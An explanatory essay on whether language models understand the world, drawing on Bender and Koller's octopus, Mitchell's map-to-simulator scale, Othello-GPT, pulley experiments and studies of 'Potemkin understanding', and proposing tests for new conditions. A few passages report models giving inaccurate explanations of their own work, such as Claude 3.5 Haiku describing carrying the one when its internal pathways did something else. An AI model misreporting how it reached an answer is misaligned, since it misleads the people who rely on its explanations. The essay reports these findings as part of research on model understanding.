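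*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes this kind of reply, arguing that the relations among a text model's representations are rich enough to approximate grounding in the senses. But in Balestriero and LeCun's 2026 comparison with the vision network DINOv2, even the best text network shared fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours on average, so text and vision networks may differ in much of their structure.

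The octopus has no photographs, so it could know the whole triangle and still be unable to point to Ash. But the castaway facing the bear only needs a sentence about sticks and bears, and an octopus that had learned from a library of survival manuals might produce a good one. Bender and Koller answer that more text wouldn't help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus can only memorise. Chinchilla, a model trained only on text, generalised from a few explained examples to a rule that none of the examples had followed.

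Unlike the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns only from text, many current leading systems have also trained on images and on the results of running programs. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with such data. They also accept that Java code on the web includes tests pairing inputs with correct outputs, which give a learner some grounding if its developer has equipped it to recognise them. Strictly read, their argument therefore doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, and the system's success at unfamiliar games doesn't refute it. The point about Java also weakens their argument as applied to text-only models, because the web contains many questions paired with correct answers.

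### Maps, orreries and simulators

Mitchell, a computer scientist, calls the word "understanding" ill-defined but thinks one key part of it is having compressed models of how things work. These models capture causes, and a person can run them to make predictions. Her example of a system without such a model is a network that learned to classify skin lesions. Photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler, so the network treated rulers as a sign of cancer.

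Mitchell used a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models of the solar system by the questions they help to answer. A look-up table covers only the questions stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes forces can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5 per cent heavier. Mitchell compared language models' knowledge of places and dates to a map, and their ability to follow who is doing what in a story to an orrery. She knew of little evidence that language models contain anything like a simulator.

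In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell describes changing her mind about Othello-GPT. The first results didn't impress her, because a nonlinear probe might have computed the board state itself. She was impressed when linear probes later succeeded, and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove that result. But she compares the network's many local rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles on circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the motions of the planets, and doubts that such rules could easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. In February 2025 she concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still lacking.

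Newer results are evidence of more capable world models on Andreas's scale. A fine-tuned language model can now predict a simulated household's exact response to almost any action, so it has at least an orrery. The experiment included new rooms but didn't change the household's rules, so it didn't test whether the model has what Andreas calls a simulator.

Mitchell doubts that asking whether a system "has a world model" will settle much, because nobody had rigorously defined the term when she wrote. She would instead ask which questions the model should be able to answer, how much work it takes to get the answers, and how far the model would help the system adapt to something new. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg have since offered a formal definition, but they too say that the crucial question is often whether good performance will extend beyond the test cases.

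### Why the domino never falls

Gupta and Pruthi argue that a system could track every object and change of state and still not grasp why something happens. Their main example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling, arranged to test whether a number is prime. To test 641, you line up 641 dominoes at the input and tip the first. If the number has a divisor other than 1 and itself, the dominoes along one branch fall. If not, the dominoes along another branch fall.

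A domino on the first branch never falls because 641 is prime. A system that tracks each domino can correctly answer that the domino's neighbour never fell, and that the neighbour's neighbour never fell, but these facts are not the explanation.

Their other cases come from mathematics and physics. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is an extreme case, since a computer has checked it but mathematicians still have to work out what it does. In physics, Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons can occupy only certain orbits and jump between them, which he used to explain why atoms emit light only at sharply defined frequencies. Karl Popper held that someone who can picture the jumps but doesn't know what Bohr introduced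 them to explain doesn't understand the theory as the solution to a problem. The transformer that predicted planetary orbits without finding a force has a similar gap.

One objection is that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if states can contain anything, someone can rescue the theory from any failure by adding richer ones, and the explanation then comes entirely from the added states. That is a fair criticism of adding states after a failure, but whether a particular network represents primality is an empirical question. Researchers could look for that representation with a probe, edit it and check whether the network predicts that the other branch will fall.

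The concept of a prime number would also change what the system can do. Anyone who has it can check whether 641 is prime by dividing it by the nine primes up to 23, without tracing how the dominoes fall. They could also predict what a prime-testing machine made of water pipes would do, which knowledge of dominoes wouldn't help with.

Gupta and Pruthi claim that tracking states isn't enough for understanding, not that AI systems can't understand. They call their standard human-level, but people often fall short of it. They cite a discussion of a famous one-sentence proof by Don Zagier, which many mathematicians can verify but struggle to understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of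 them, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. They had overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures.

The standard may still be right, since some people meet it for some subjects. But failing it doesn't distinguish machines from people, because a student who uses Bohr's orbits in a chemistry exam without having heard of spectral lines also fails it. Queloz and Beckmann add that people often assemble their understanding only when they need it. Someone who has to explain Kepler's laws to their children works through them on paper, revising until the explanation is coherent, so a fair test would let a language model write out its reasoning too.

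### Pulleys that lift nothing

Psychologists have long used pulleys to study how people picture machines at work. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave pulley problems to four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The task was to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a load. With an advantage of 2, you pull half as hard but pull twice as much rope. The models saw only the source code for each diagram, so they had to work out the layout from coordinates.

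In the first experiment, the models had to state the mechanical advantage, which ranged from 1 to 5, of the pulley systems in 810 diagrams. They were right 23 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They mostly ignored irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope, and their estimates rose with the number of pulleys. After the researchers controlled for pulley count and other visible features, the true advantage helped to explain only GPT-4o's estimates. The models were apparently counting pulleys, which gives a rough estimate but fails when a pulley only changes the rope's direction.

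The other two experiments asked which of two systems had the greater advantage, or needed less force, when only one of them worked.

| The system that didn't work | Models tested | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| The same parts, placed at random | 4 | 81% |
| The same parts, connected so that no force reached the weight | 2 | 51% |

The models could tell an orderly pulley system from a jumbled one, but the two models in the last experiment couldn't tell a working system from a broken one that looked just as orderly. Their explanations were also unreliable. GPT-4 once chose the working system, saying it had more pulleys, when both had three.

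Robertson and Wolff didn't give the task to people, and few people could work out a pulley system from a list of coordinates. The models they tested are also old, but the design is worth repeating on current ones because the last pairs had the same easy clues and differed only in the mechanism.

A related experiment tested whether models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that the same exam is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things as people do. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1,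 about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. But after a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to write or edit an example. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and then correctly said the two words don't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann think it may instead be an unfamiliar kind of understanding, because a language model runs many mechanisms in parallel and may use different ones to explain a task and to do it. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum at about 92 and another computes its last digit, 5. But when asked how it got 95, the model describes carrying the one.

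In their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case correctly activates mechanisms that reflect the structure of the subject, and those mechanisms control the output. They cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku read a pregnant patient's symptoms and suggested asking about visual disturbances. The model had activated a representation of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, although the prompt didn't name it. When researchers suppressed that representation, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fitted a rival diagnosis.

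A wrong answer can then mean either that the model lacks the right mechanism or that less reliable mechanisms overrode it. Queloz and Beckmann cite Rai and colleagues, who studied models that failed to balance brackets. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. Defenders of this account have to find the right mechanism before they can say a model has it, as Rai and colleagues did, because otherwise they could explain away every failure by assuming a hidden one.

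### Predictions for new conditions

Even a perfect score on a familiar subject may be little evidence of how a system will do on an unfamiliar one. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. They give the same answer to every question about that map. Each is then told which of the 15 possible connections exist in a new network of six places. One system draws a new map, and the other keeps using the old one. No test on the first map could have revealed this difference. By this reasoning, Othello-GPT's internal board is evidence that a network can use a representation, while the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also test whether a system can acquire one.

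Pulleys could test all these ideas. The table gives a change of conditions for each and the result it predicts.

| What the system may or may not have | Change of conditions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A link between words and things (Bender and Koller) | Train one model on text alone and another on text, images and the results of actions, then ask both to design a hoist from unusual parts | The text-only model fails, however much text it has read |
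| A causal model it can run (Mitchell) | Cut one rope in a familiar system | With such a model, it predicts which loads drop; if it only counts pulleys, its answer doesn't change |
| A grasp of why the machine works (Gupta and Pruthi) | Replace the pulleys with levers or hydraulic pistons | If it grasps that force is traded for distance, it needs few or no new examples |
| Sound mechanisms that other mechanisms outvote (Queloz and Beckmann) | Strengthen the mechanism that tracks the rope | Errors on broken systems largely disappear without further training |
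| The ability to acquire a new representation (Wu) | Supply observations of a machine that follows unfamiliar rules | Skill with ordinary pulleys doesn't guarantee success |

A system could pass some of these tests and fail others, and an engineer would then learn more from the list of results than from a yes-or-no answer about whether it understands pulleys. Someone who shares Sutton's view that intelligence is about achieving goals could accept those results without going on to ask whether the system understands.

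Bender and Koller might not accept that a text-only model understands language, even if it designed a good hoist. They considered what would follow if models trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translations to learn from, came to translate as well as models trained on translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They could say the same about designing a hoist. Their forecast about what a text-only model can do would have failed, but their definition of meaning would be unaffected, because it concerns what the model's words are connected to and not how well the hoist works.
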